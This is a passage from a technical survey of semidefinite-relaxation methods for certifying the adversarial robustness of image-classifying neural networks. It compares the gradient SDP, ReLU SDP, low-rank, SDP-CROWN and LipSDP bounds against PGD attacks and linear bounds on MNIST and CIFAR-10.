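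The bound is restricted to one hidden layer because its objective must be quadratic. With two hidden layers, the gradient of the margin contains a separate set of activation derivatives for each layer, and multiplying by $t$ gives products of three variables. The matrix $yy^\top$ contains only products of two, so the objective no longer fits the form $\langle M, P \rangle$. Each further layer raises the degree of the objective by one.

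Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the change in each layer's values as a variable instead of writing the gradient as one expression. A quadratic constraint on each unit requires its output to change by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. The constraints stay quadratic at any depth, and the dual is again an SDP. On an MNIST network that they describe as having eight layers, with 64 units in each hidden layer, this method bounded the gradient norm for one class score by about 8,300. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave a bound of 82 million, and the steepest slope among 200,000 sampled inputs was about 1,130. Computing the SDP bound took five and a half minutes per class. They use it to measure trained networks and leave training with it to future work.

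## What the SDP-trained MNIST network achieved

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by training five networks with 500 hidden units each. The five differ in the loss and in the penalty added to it. They also tried wider networks, which were not much more accurate.

| Training | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | None |
| Frobenius | Hinge | 0.08 × (Frobenius norm of first layer + norm of second-layer weights) |
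| Spectral | Hinge | 0.09 × (spectral norm of first layer + norm of second-layer weights) |
| Adversarial | Cross-entropy | 0.5 × loss under PGD with perturbations up to 0.3 |
| SDP | Hinge | Dual form of the gradient SDP bound |

For every network, the researchers chose the loss and other settings that gave the lowest PGD error at ε = 0.1. They therefore tuned even the SDP-trained network to resist an attack rather than to get the best certificate, so a different penalty strength might have given a lower certified error.

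The PGD attack started from a random point in the ball and restarted five times. It used the cross-entropy loss even on networks trained with the hinge loss, because attacks on the hinge loss worked badly. Those attacks probably worked badly because the hinge loss is flat wherever the correct class leads by enough, so it has no gradient to follow there. The researchers computed the gradient SDP, spectral and Frobenius upper bounds on all 10,000 test images.

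### Attack results and certificates for the five networks

The SDP-trained network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. PGD raised its error to 15% or 16% at ε = 0.1 (the paper gives both figures), and the certified error was 35%. The network also held up well against two other attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, although it was not trained on any attacks.

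The gradient SDP bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but it wasn't always useful. On the Frobenius network it was fairly close to the PGD error, but that error was high. The adversarially trained network had a PGD error of only 11%, but the bound was too far above that to give a useful certificate. Only the SDP-trained network was robust and had a bound low enough to certify it.

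The SDP-trained network is provably more robust than the Frobenius and spectral networks. Their error rates under PGD, which are lower bounds on their worst-case error, were higher than the certified upper bound on the SDP-trained network's error, so a better attack can't reverse the ranking. The adversarially trained network had a lower error rate under PGD than the SDP-trained one, 11% compared with about 16%, but both rates are only lower bounds on worst-case error. A stronger attack could have changed the order, and in 2018 nobody had a certificate that ruled this out.

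*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) tested the gradient SDP bound on other image classifiers, which used smooth activation functions and had not been trained for this bound. The bound was informative only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. The test is a little unfair because it counts the bound as vacuous on every network with more than one hidden layer, where the bound does not apply. Still, the result fits the Stanford finding that a network of useful size has to be trained for this bound for the bound to be very informative.

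### The comparison with the LP-trained network

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published their method for training on a linear bound shortly after the first version of *Certified Defenses* appeared. They then supplied a network trained with their method, of the same shape as the SDP-trained network, and Raghunathan and colleagues computed the linear and semidefinite bounds on both networks at ε = 0.1.

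| Network | PGD error | Gradient SDP bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP-trained | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The true worst-case error is therefore between 15% and 35% for the SDP-trained network and between 22% and 26% for the LP-trained one. The SDP-trained network made fewer errors under attack than the LP-trained network, although its guarantee was weaker. Because the ranges overlap, the table does not show which network is more robust.

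Part of the gap between the SDP-trained and LP-trained networks' errors under attack probably existed before any attack. Dathathri and colleagues later tested an SDP-trained and an LP-trained network from the same line of work on 500 test images. The SDP-trained network had a clean error of 2.4% and a PGD error of 13.6%, while the LP-trained network had a clean error of 7.2% and a PGD error of 18.8%, so the attack added between 11 and 12 percentage points to each. The LP-trained weights may not be the ones in the table, because Raghunathan and colleagues' later paper reports a PGD error of 18% and a linear bound of 22% for an LP-trained network of this shape, both four points lower than in their earlier one.

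The table's main finding is that each network is certifiable only by the bound it was trained on. The other bound is too loose to certify many images on which the network is provably robust. On the SDP-trained network, the gradient SDP bound certifies 65% of the test images and the linear bound certifies 1%, so the linear bound misses at least 64% of the images despite the network's proven robustness on them. On the LP-trained network, at least 67% of the images are provably robust but not certified by the gradient SDP bound.

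The linear bound fails on the SDP-trained network because too many hidden units can switch on or off within the perturbation ball. Raghunathan and colleagues found that 75% of the SDP-trained network's hidden units can switch on a typical image, compared with 20% for the LP-trained network. Training on the gradient SDP bound does not penalize switching. Training on the linear bound does not penalize steep slopes far from the training images, and these slopes loosen the gradient SDP bound.

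Training on the SDP bound also left the network slow to verify with an exact solver. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a solver that searches over the on-off states of the units that can switch. For an average image, about 298 of the SDP-trained network's 500 units could switch, and the solver's quick preliminary bounds never ruled out any wrong class. The solver took 312 seconds per image on average. It took 3.7 seconds on an adversarially trained network with 400 hidden units in two layers, which was not trained for any certificate, because only about 55 of that network's units could switch.

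The pattern was soon well known. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) cites several earlier papers on it and evaluates its own networks with an exact solver, because the certified error depends heavily on the verification method.

### The cost of a certificate

Training produced a certificate for the SDP-trained network, while each of the other four networks needed the eight hours of SDP solving described earlier. Even that is fast for a bound of this kind, at about three seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The ReLU SDP bound took Raghunathan and colleagues about 25 minutes per image, so the whole test set would take about 174 days on the same four-core machine.

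With a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to lower the certified error of the SDP-trained network from 34.77% to 30.81%. The gradient SDP bound, which takes little compute, had certified 372 of the images on which their solver ran out of time. Counting an image as certified if either method succeeds gives a certified error of 27.09%.

### Shallow network or loose bound

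Both 16% and 35% were far from the best robustness known on MNIST. The reference point was a large four-layer convolutional network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained against PGD. It had no certificate, but its error under attack was below 3% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, with perturbations three times as large, the strongest of several attacks raised its error to 11%.

Raghunathan and colleagues asked how much of this shortfall came from their method and how much from having only two layers. Their adversarially trained network helps to separate the two, since it was trained much like Madry's but had the same shape as the SDP-trained network. Its PGD error was 11%, not far below 16%. They concluded that most of the gap came from having fewer layers rather than from conservatism in the SDP bound.

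Going from Madry's network to the small adversarially trained one raises the error under attack by at least 8 percentage points, and going from there to the SDP-trained one raises it by about another 5. The architecture therefore affects this error more than the training objective does.

Measured by certified error, though, the shortfall runs from below 3% to 35%. The largest part, 19 points, is the gap between the PGD error and the certified error of the same network. Depth can't directly explain this gap, which must come from a weak attack or a loose bound. The comparison with the adversarially trained network doesn't show which. Later work showed that nearly all of the gap came from looseness in the gradient SDP bound. On 500 images, the ReLU SDP bound certified an error of 14.8% for the same weights, while PGD reached 13.6%.

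"Depth" may also be the wrong name for the architectural part. The four-layer network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained against PGD for their later paper was fully connected, and its PGD error was 9%, only about two points below the shallow network's 11%. Tjeng and colleagues report 4.1% for an adversarially trained four-layer network with two convolutional layers. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and training details, but it suggests that convolution helped much more than depth. The later Stanford paper also credits the convolutional architecture for the lower errors that Tjeng and colleagues certified.

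A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many weights are zero or repeated, so the gradient SDP bound applies in principle to a network whose single hidden layer is convolutional. The derivation does not hold for networks with more than one hidden layer.

### The planned extension to deeper networks

After comparing their network with Madry's in *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues write that they are extending the approach to deeper networks and are optimistic about getting better bounds there. Wong and Kolter's linear method already worked on deeper networks and had produced a four-layer convolutional network with a certified error of 5.7% at ε = 0.1.

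No network with more than one hidden layer trained on the gradient SDP bound seems to have been published. The same three researchers worked on deeper networks within the year, but they used a different relaxation, the ReLU SDP bound, and only to certify networks after training. Their later paper describes the gradient SDP bound as restricted to two layers. In a review published by NeurIPS (2018), one of that paper's reviewers called the two approaches "essentially completely different" and doubted that the older one could scale beyond a single hidden layer. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which trains networks to resist the most harmful misclassifications, notes that the SDP method was limited to two-layer fully connected networks and builds on Wong and Kolter's method instead.

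The ReLU SDP bound could not simply replace the old bound in the training objective. It took 25 minutes per image on the machine that Raghunathan and colleagues used, so one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost three years. Training the dual variables alongside the weights would also work much less well than it did with the old bound. The old bound needed only 45 vectors of dual variables for the whole network, while the ReLU SDP bound needs a separate set for every image and every wrong class, or 540,000 sets on MNIST. If training stored them all, each set would normally be updated once per pass through the data, and the weights would change many times between updates.

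## Certifying networks that were not trained for the certificate

The ReLU SDP bound takes too much computation to use as a training objective, but certification after training runs only once per image. Raghunathan and colleagues designed the bound for networks trained without regard to it. Unlike the gradient SDP bound, it works at any depth and considers only inputs inside the perturbation ball.

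### The ReLU as quadratic constraints

Three conditions describe a ReLU with input $x$ and output $z = \max(x, 0)$ exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

The equation requires $z$ to be either zero or $x$, and the inequalities select the larger one. A quadratic condition can also express the limits on an input, because $l \le x \le u$ holds exactly when $(x - l)(x - u) \le 0$, or equivalently $x^2 \le (l + u)x - lu$.

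The rest follows the MAXCUT relaxation. A vector $v$ collects the constant 1, the pixels and the values of all hidden units, and the matrix $P = vv^\top$ contains every product of two of them. The constraints and the margin are linear in the entries of $P$. Keeping $P \succeq 0$ but dropping the rank-one requirement gives an SDP whose maximum is at least the worst-case margin. Further layers only make $v$ longer. Their constraints stay quadratic because each one multiplies a unit's output by a linear function of the layer before.

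In the relaxed problem, each number in $v$ becomes a vector and each product becomes an inner product. The vector $e$ for the constant has length one, and the component of another vector along $e$ stands for the original number. Take the earlier example of a unit that stays off, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between $-6ε$ and $-4ε$. The limits on $x$ confine its vector to a ball of radius $ε$ around $-5εe$. The equation makes $z$ perpendicular to $z - x$, so $z$ lies on the sphere that has the line from 0 to $x$ as a diameter. The largest component along $e$ on that sphere is

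$$\tfrac12 \big( x \cdot e + \|x\| \big).$$

This is zero if $x$ points directly away from $e$. If $x$ tilts sideways, its length grows relative to the size of its component along $e$, and the bound becomes slightly positive. The worst tilt gives 0.05ε, while the true maximum is zero and the gradient SDP bound is ε. With the ball centred at $-500ε$, the ReLU SDP bound falls to 0.0005ε, but the gradient SDP bound is still ε.

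The bound needs extra constraints in deep networks because, by the same formula, long vectors allow the output to rise. Anything that keeps the vectors short therefore tightens the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues use interval arithmetic to find a range for every hidden unit and add the matching quadratic limit to the SDP. When they left these limits out of the hidden layers, the certified error was above 90%.

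Coupling the neurons matters more as layers get wider. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a layer of $m$ units with $d$ inputs, where each input weight is randomly −1 or 1, each output weight is 1, and the ball has radius 1, centred at zero. The linear bound on the output is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the ReLU SDP bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. An input of random signs gives an output of about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$. When $m$ and $d$ are similar, the SDP bound is therefore too large by at most a constant factor, while the linear bound is too large by a factor that grows at least like $\sqrt d$.

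### Three MNIST networks from 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the bound on the SDP-trained network, the LP-trained network and a network they had trained against PGD. The third network had four layers, with 200, 100 and 50 hidden units. The table shows the error on the same 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1.

| Network | PGD error | ReLU SDP bound | Linear bound | Gradient SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
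| SDP-trained, two layers | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| LP-trained, two layers | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarially trained, four layers | 9% | 18% | 100% | Does not apply |

The ReLU SDP bound gave the lowest certified error on all three networks, although none of them was trained with it. Even on the LP-trained network, it was slightly tighter than the linear bound minimized in training. The linear bound fails on the SDP-trained network because many of that network's hidden units can switch on or off within the ball. The linear bound treats each of these units separately, so the errors add up, while the ReLU SDP bound limits how large they can all be at once.

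The linear bound can do somewhat better on the four-layer network than its figure of 100%. To keep the comparison fair, both bounds used interval arithmetic to get ranges for the hidden units, and these ranges become wide after a few layers. Later work with a different implementation of the linear bound certified 26.6% of images on the same network.

On the four-layer network, 9% of the images were classified correctly under PGD but not certified. To see whether such images were vulnerable, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far the correct class led after the attack. The average lead was 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones. They suggested that a stronger attack might succeed on many of the uncertified images, but later results showed that most of the 9% on the four-layer network were robust.

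### A solver for larger networks

The interior-point solver used in 2018 could not handle convolutional networks of realistic size. Dathathri and colleagues replaced it with SDP-FO, which minimizes the dual of the same SDP by gradient steps. The dual variables must keep a certain matrix positive semidefinite. Enforcing this directly would be slow, so SDP-FO computes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue and, if it is negative, raises the diagonal by that amount and loosens the bound accordingly. Any non-negative dual variables therefore give a valid bound. As in the 2018 training method, the Lanczos algorithm computes the eigenvector for each gradient step, so the solver never has to store the matrix. SDP-FO takes 15,000 steps on a fully connected network and up to 150,000 on a convolutional one. On one GPU, each problem took at most about 15 minutes for the fully connected network and three hours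 for the convolutional one. On ten images where the interior-point solver could find the exact optimum, SDP-FO's margin was worse by 0.10 on average. The exact optimum was 0.80 away from the margin that PGD reached, so most of the gap between SDP-FO and PGD came from the relaxation or the attack rather than the solver.

The next table shows accuracies reported by Dathathri and colleagues, so higher numbers are better. They tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 means each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps. All figures are for 500 test images.

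| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified, ReLU SDP | Certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST, ε = 0.1* | | | | |
| SDP-trained, two layers | 97.6% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| LP-trained, two layers | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Adversarial, four layers | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial, three layers | 96.8% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 33.2% |
| Adversarial, convolutional | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
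| *MNIST, ε = 0.05* | | | | |
| Ordinary training, three layers | 98.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| *CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255* | | | | |
| Smaller convolutional, mixed training | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Larger convolutional, adversarial | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

"Mixed" training gives equal weight to the ordinary and the adversarial loss. The smaller convolutional networks have about 10,000 neurons and the larger one about 20,000.

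Much of the gain on the four-layer network came from better ranges for its hidden units. SDP-FO certified 83.0% of the images with ranges from interval arithmetic, as in 2018, and 91.2% in a separate run with ranges from CROWN, the linear propagation method. PGD accuracy was 93.4%, so the better ranges certified about four fifths of the images that had withstood PGD but had not been certified.

### Robustness that the training certificate missed

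On the SDP-trained network, only six of the 500 images were robust to PGD but uncertified. The gradient SDP bound had failed to certify about 20 percentage points of the network's robustness. Minimizing a loose bound can therefore make a network much more robust than the bound can prove.

The new certificates also show that the SDP-trained network is more robust than the LP-trained network on these 500 images, which the 2018 bounds could not establish. The SDP-trained network has a worst-case error of at most 14.8%, while the LP-trained network has one of at least 18.8%, because PGD reaches that error. Training had nevertheless produced a weaker guarantee for the SDP-trained network.

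The four-layer adversarially trained network does better still, with a worst-case error of at most 9.0%, compared with at least 13.6% for the SDP-trained network. With a tight enough bound, it can therefore be proved more robust than the SDP-trained network, even though it was trained without any certificate.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the adversarially trained network has four layers and the SDP-trained network has two. The adversarially trained network from *Certified Defenses*, with one layer of 500 hidden units, would make a fairer comparison. It also had a lower PGD error than the SDP-trained network, but neither table includes it, so it is unknown how much of that advantage would remain after certification.

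The two tables also differ in ways that make small changes between them hard to interpret. They use different test images, and on the SDP-trained network the linear bound certifies 3% of images in the first table and 39.5% in the second. The ReLU SDP bound on this network rises from 80% to 85.2%. Better ranges for hidden units cannot explain either change, because interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges when there is only one hidden layer. One possible cause is the treatment of black pixels. The 2018 formulation lets every pixel vary by ε in both directions. Forbidding values darker than black would halve the range of the background pixels that fill most of an MNIST image. Neither paper explains the differences, so it is safer to compare bounds within one table than across the two.

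### Training choices that help certification

Networks trained without a certificate differ a lot in how easy they are to certify. Dathathri and colleagues trained the larger CIFAR-10 network a second time, against perturbations of 4.4/255 instead of 2.2/255, and certified both versions at 2/255. PGD accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 62.0%, while certified accuracy rose from 32.8% to 46.0%. Training against the larger perturbations also lowered clean accuracy from 80.3% to 72.0%.

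On the smaller architecture, training against the larger perturbations almost removed the SDP's advantage over the linear bound. The ReLU SDP bound certified 40.0% of images and the linear bound 38.9%, although the SDP bound was tested on 100 images and the linear bound on 1,000. At ε = 8/255, mixed training gave this architecture higher clean accuracy than purely adversarial training (56.7% versus 46.9%) but lower certified accuracy (9.0% versus 18.0%).

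SDP-FO can also certify properties that linear methods cannot express directly. Dathathri and colleagues applied it to the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which generates an image from a short code. They checked whether small changes to the code could make the decoded digit differ too much from the original, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences. The SDP can include this quadratic measure directly, while a linear program would need a further relaxation. SDP-FO verified the decoder for changes to the code about 50 times as large as those interval bounds could verify. Each problem took up to seven hours.

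### Looser bounds on larger and deeper networks

SDP-FO needs little enough memory to run on much larger networks than these, but its bounds are looser on them. With adversarial training at 2.2/255, the smaller CIFAR-10 architecture has a PGD accuracy of 53.8% and a certified accuracy of 39.6% on a sample of 100 images. The larger one has a higher PGD accuracy, 64.0%, but a lower certified accuracy, 32.8%. Dathathri and colleagues found a still wider gap between the two accuracies in preliminary tests on even larger networks, and concluded that progress would need a better formulation or a better optimizer. The gap is also wide for larger perturbations. On an MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3, PGD accuracy was 80.0% and certified accuracy 43.4%.

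Depth is one likely reason for the looseness. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when the ReLU SDP relaxation is exact, meaning that its optimal value equals the true one and its solution gives the best attack. The theorems concern a modified attack problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest input change, in the ℓ2 norm, that brings the network's last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a target vector.

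For a network with one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation of this problem is exact if ρ is small enough and the weights and the target satisfy certain conditions. It is also exact if ρ is so large that the attacker doesn't need to change the input. In between, it can be loose. For a single ReLU with an input of −1 and a target output of 1, the relaxation is loose when ½ ≤ ρ < 1 and exact otherwise.

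The result does not extend to ordinary misclassification, where the attacker only needs a wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Zhang treats that problem as the limit in which ρ and the distance to the target both go to infinity, and reports that the relaxation is then generally loose. For example, under ℓ∞ perturbations, the earlier network with one hidden layer of two units has a true maximum of 2ε but a ReLU SDP bound of 2.41ε.

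With more layers, even the modified problem usually has a loose relaxation. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, but the relaxation of the double version is harder to make exact. With one ReLU, the target confines the vector for its output to a ball, and the shortest vector in that ball points along $e$, as a real number's vector must. With a second ReLU on top, the vector for the first one's output only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola. Some vectors in that region point in other directions and are only slightly longer, so one of them can be the solution to the relaxed problem. This explanation fits Zhang's experiments on a convolutional MNIST network, where the relaxation was exact in every test of the first layer alone and in no test that included two or more layers.

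An inexact relaxation can still be useful, as the 91.0% certified accuracy on a four-layer network shows. Depth creates a separate difficulty for the solvers. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, point out that these solvers rely on strict feasibility, which means that some matrix satisfies all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Without such a matrix, the primal and dual optima may differ, and numerical errors can become severe.

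Ueda and colleagues measured how close a problem is to losing this property by computing how large the smallest eigenvalue of a permitted matrix can be. They used networks with only 20 units per layer, images of 5 by 5 pixels, and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic, so neither size nor ordinary rounding error was the obstacle. On MNIST, the value was about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with two layers and fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers added, up to eight. With ten or more layers, it was zero to within numerical error. The solver finished 98% of the problems with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with 16. Published benchmark networks with two to nine layers of 100 units had the same difficulty, whether their training was ordinary, adversarial or certified.

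Ueda and colleagues suggest that this failure, more than the computational demands, may explain why leading verifiers rarely use SDPs. The tests on tiny networks partly support this explanation, since computational demands played no part there. Ueda and colleagues developed five modifications of the SDP that solved 88% of the problems on which existing methods had failed. They also found that the limits on each hidden unit's range contribute to the failure, and they call these limits harmful and without benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 result, in which the certificates became vacuous without the limits. The same constraints can tighten a bound on a shallow network but make the SDP unsolvable on a deep one. But weak duality doesn't depend on strict feasibility, so any dual solution a solver reaches still gives a valid, though perhaps loose, certificate.

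### Low-rank solvers

A more recent approach makes the SDP smaller by restricting the rank of its matrix. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, $P$ has nearly a million entries. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) write $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has at most ten columns and so fewer than 10,000 entries. This form guarantees that $P$ is positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so an optimizer may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

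Chiu and Zhang deal with this through the dual, which is the same for every rank. Their optimizer returns dual variables along with its solution, and these give a valid bound even if the solution is not optimal. If the bound is not yet tight, they add a column to $U$, use the eigenvector of the dual matrix's most negative eigenvalue to improve the solution, and repeat. In their experience, ten columns were enough to make the remaining gap negligible, although a guarantee can require a number of columns proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. Because the dual is shared, the certificate cannot be tighter than the full SDP's, but it is faster to compute.

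The tests used three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, and ℓ2 perturbations. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 that each network classified correctly, and the average time per image. The low-rank column is for the stronger version of the method, which also uses tight ranges for the hidden units. The α,β-CROWN verifier combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and had a limit of 300 seconds.

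| Training, ℓ2 radius | Robust to PGD | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | Best linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Linear bound, 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| Linear bound, 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |
| Ordinary, 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
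| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

At the smaller radii, the low-rank method certified nearly every image on which the PGD attack failed, and it ran on a laptop. Its advantage over branch and bound grew with the radius on the adversarially and ordinarily trained networks.

These results are also relevant to the question of depth, because all three networks have the same architecture. At radius 1.0, the adversarially trained network is certifiably robust on 762 images, while the network trained on a linear bound can be robust on at most 755. So training without a certificate can match or slightly beat certified training with the same architecture. However, the counts exclude images that a network misclassifies without any attack, and both networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, while the test used ℓ2 perturbations. The comparison also does not directly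 test training on an SDP bound.

### SDP-CROWN

The low-rank method still becomes too slow at around 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN, the hybrid method that Chiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the propagation of linear functions and uses an SDP only to improve their constant terms. A layer of $n$ ReLUs whose inputs lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around zero shows the effect. For each unit, the upper line of the triangle relaxation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) \le x_i/2 + ρ/2$. Adding the lines for all the units gives

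$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i x_i + \tfrac{n}{2}\,ρ .$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) = x_i/2 + |x_i|/2$, and the absolute values of the entries of a vector of length $ρ$ add up to at most $\sqrt n\,ρ$, the last term can be $\tfrac{\sqrt n}{2}ρ$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. SDP-CROWN obtains this constant from the dual of a small SDP. For balls that are not centred at zero, the same dual gives a formula with one adjustable number per layer, and any positive value yields a valid bound.

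Chiu and colleagues compared it with other verifiers on 200 images per network. "Product of norms" is the simplest Lipschitz bound, which multiplies together each layer's largest stretching factor. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier, run with a 300-second limit.

| Network | Neurons | PGD accuracy | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
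| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 9,326 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 20% (201 s) | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

On the largest network, SDP-CROWN certified far more images than branch and bound, in about a quarter of the time. However, it does not fully replace an SDP. On the small MNIST network, the low-rank method certified 53% of the images, almost all of those on which the PGD attack failed, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN's improvement is also specific to ℓ2 perturbations. For the ℓ∞ ball, the box that linear propagation uses is already the exact input set, so it adds no looseness.

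The networks in this test are not verification-agnostic either, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them with a penalty on the norms of their weight matrices, aiming for a Lipschitz constant of at most one. This retraining explains why multiplying the norms, which takes about a second for a whole network, certified 47.5% of images on the largest one. It probably helps SDP-CROWN as well, because the method needs a ball that contains the values of each layer, and the simplest way to find the ball's radius is to multiply the norms of the preceding layers. On a network with large weights, these balls would grow quickly with depth, and SDP-CROWN's advantage over ordinary linear propagation could be much smaller.

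## Training under a semidefinite limit on the Lipschitz constant

The norm penalty that Chiu and colleagues added before testing SDP-CROWN is a simple form of Lipschitz-constrained training. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If training keeps this factor small, the same number can be used to certify every image. The penalty only controls the product of the layers' norms, which often greatly overstates the constant. A semidefinite condition called LipSDP gives a tighter bound at any depth, and since 2020 several groups have built it into training.

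### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose the vector of class scores moves by at most $L$ times the Euclidean distance that the input moves. A change of length ε then moves the scores by at most $Lε$. For a wrong class to catch up with the correct one, the shortest move is to raise one score and lower the other, each by half the lead. That moves the vector by the lead divided by $\sqrt 2$, so an image is certified if

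$$f_{\bar y}(\bar x) - f_y(\bar x) \;>\; \sqrt2\, L\, \varepsilon \quad \text{for every wrong class } y.$$

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove this test in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced LipSDP. With $L = 1$, a lead of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.35. The Lipschitz constant of a pair's score difference can replace $\sqrt2 L$ and is never larger, but it must be computed separately for each pair, as in the gradient SDP bound.

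LipSDP measures distance in the ℓ2 norm, while most of the results so far concern ℓ∞ perturbations. If each of $d$ pixels changes by ε, the change has ℓ2 length $\sqrt d\,ε$, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius $r$ guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of $r/\sqrt d$. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can increase a linear function with weights $w$ by at most $ε\|w\|_1$, while the bound converted from ℓ2 is $ε\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$. The two are equal if all weights have the same magnitude, but the converted bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt d$ if only one weight is nonzero.

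On MNIST this factor is 28, so covering ε = 0.1 requires an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, almost twice the largest radius in Chiu and Zhang's tests. The gradient SDP bound is also global but needs no conversion, because it limits the ℓ1 norm of the gradient directly. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε but no larger one.

### The LipSDP condition

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = V\sigma(Wx + b)$, and compare its values at two inputs. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs and $\Delta z$ the resulting difference between the hidden units' outputs. The slope of a ReLU or a tanh is always between 0 and 1, so each unit's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input, $W_k \Delta x$. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

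$$\Delta z_k\,(W_k\Delta x - \Delta z_k) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if $\|V\Delta z\|^2 \le L^2\|\Delta x\|^2$ whenever these inequalities hold. As in weak duality, multiply each inequality by a non-negative number $2λ_k$ and add the results. It is then enough that, for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$,

$$\|V\Delta z\|^2 - L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\sum_k \lambda_k\,\Delta z_k\,(W_k\Delta x - \Delta z_k) \;\le\; 0.$$

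The left side is a quadratic form, so this is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. With $T = \mathrm{diag}(λ)$, it reads

$$\begin{bmatrix} -L^2 I & W^\top T \\ TW & V^\top V - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that no eigenvalue is positive. For a trained network, the unknowns are $L^2$ and $T$, and both enter linearly, so finding the smallest $L$ is an SDP.

LipSDP can give a tighter bound than the product of layer norms, as it does for $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, but each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. With $L = 1$ and both $λ_k = 1$, the quadratic form above equals $-(\Delta x - \Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2)^2$, which is never positive, so LipSDP gives the exact constant. On the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, LipSDP does no better than the product, giving 2 instead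 of 1. Like the gradient SDP bound, LipSDP does not depend on where the units switch, because the biases cancel when two inputs are compared.

In deeper networks, the same inequality holds for every unit in every layer, and the matrix gains one block per layer. With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5 seconds to bound a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. To handle 500 layers of 100 units, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which also took about 12 minutes. Using one multiplier per layer cut this to under 4 minutes but loosened the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still calls LipSDP the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but reports severe scaling problems on deep, wide networks.

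### The counterexample to the tightest variant

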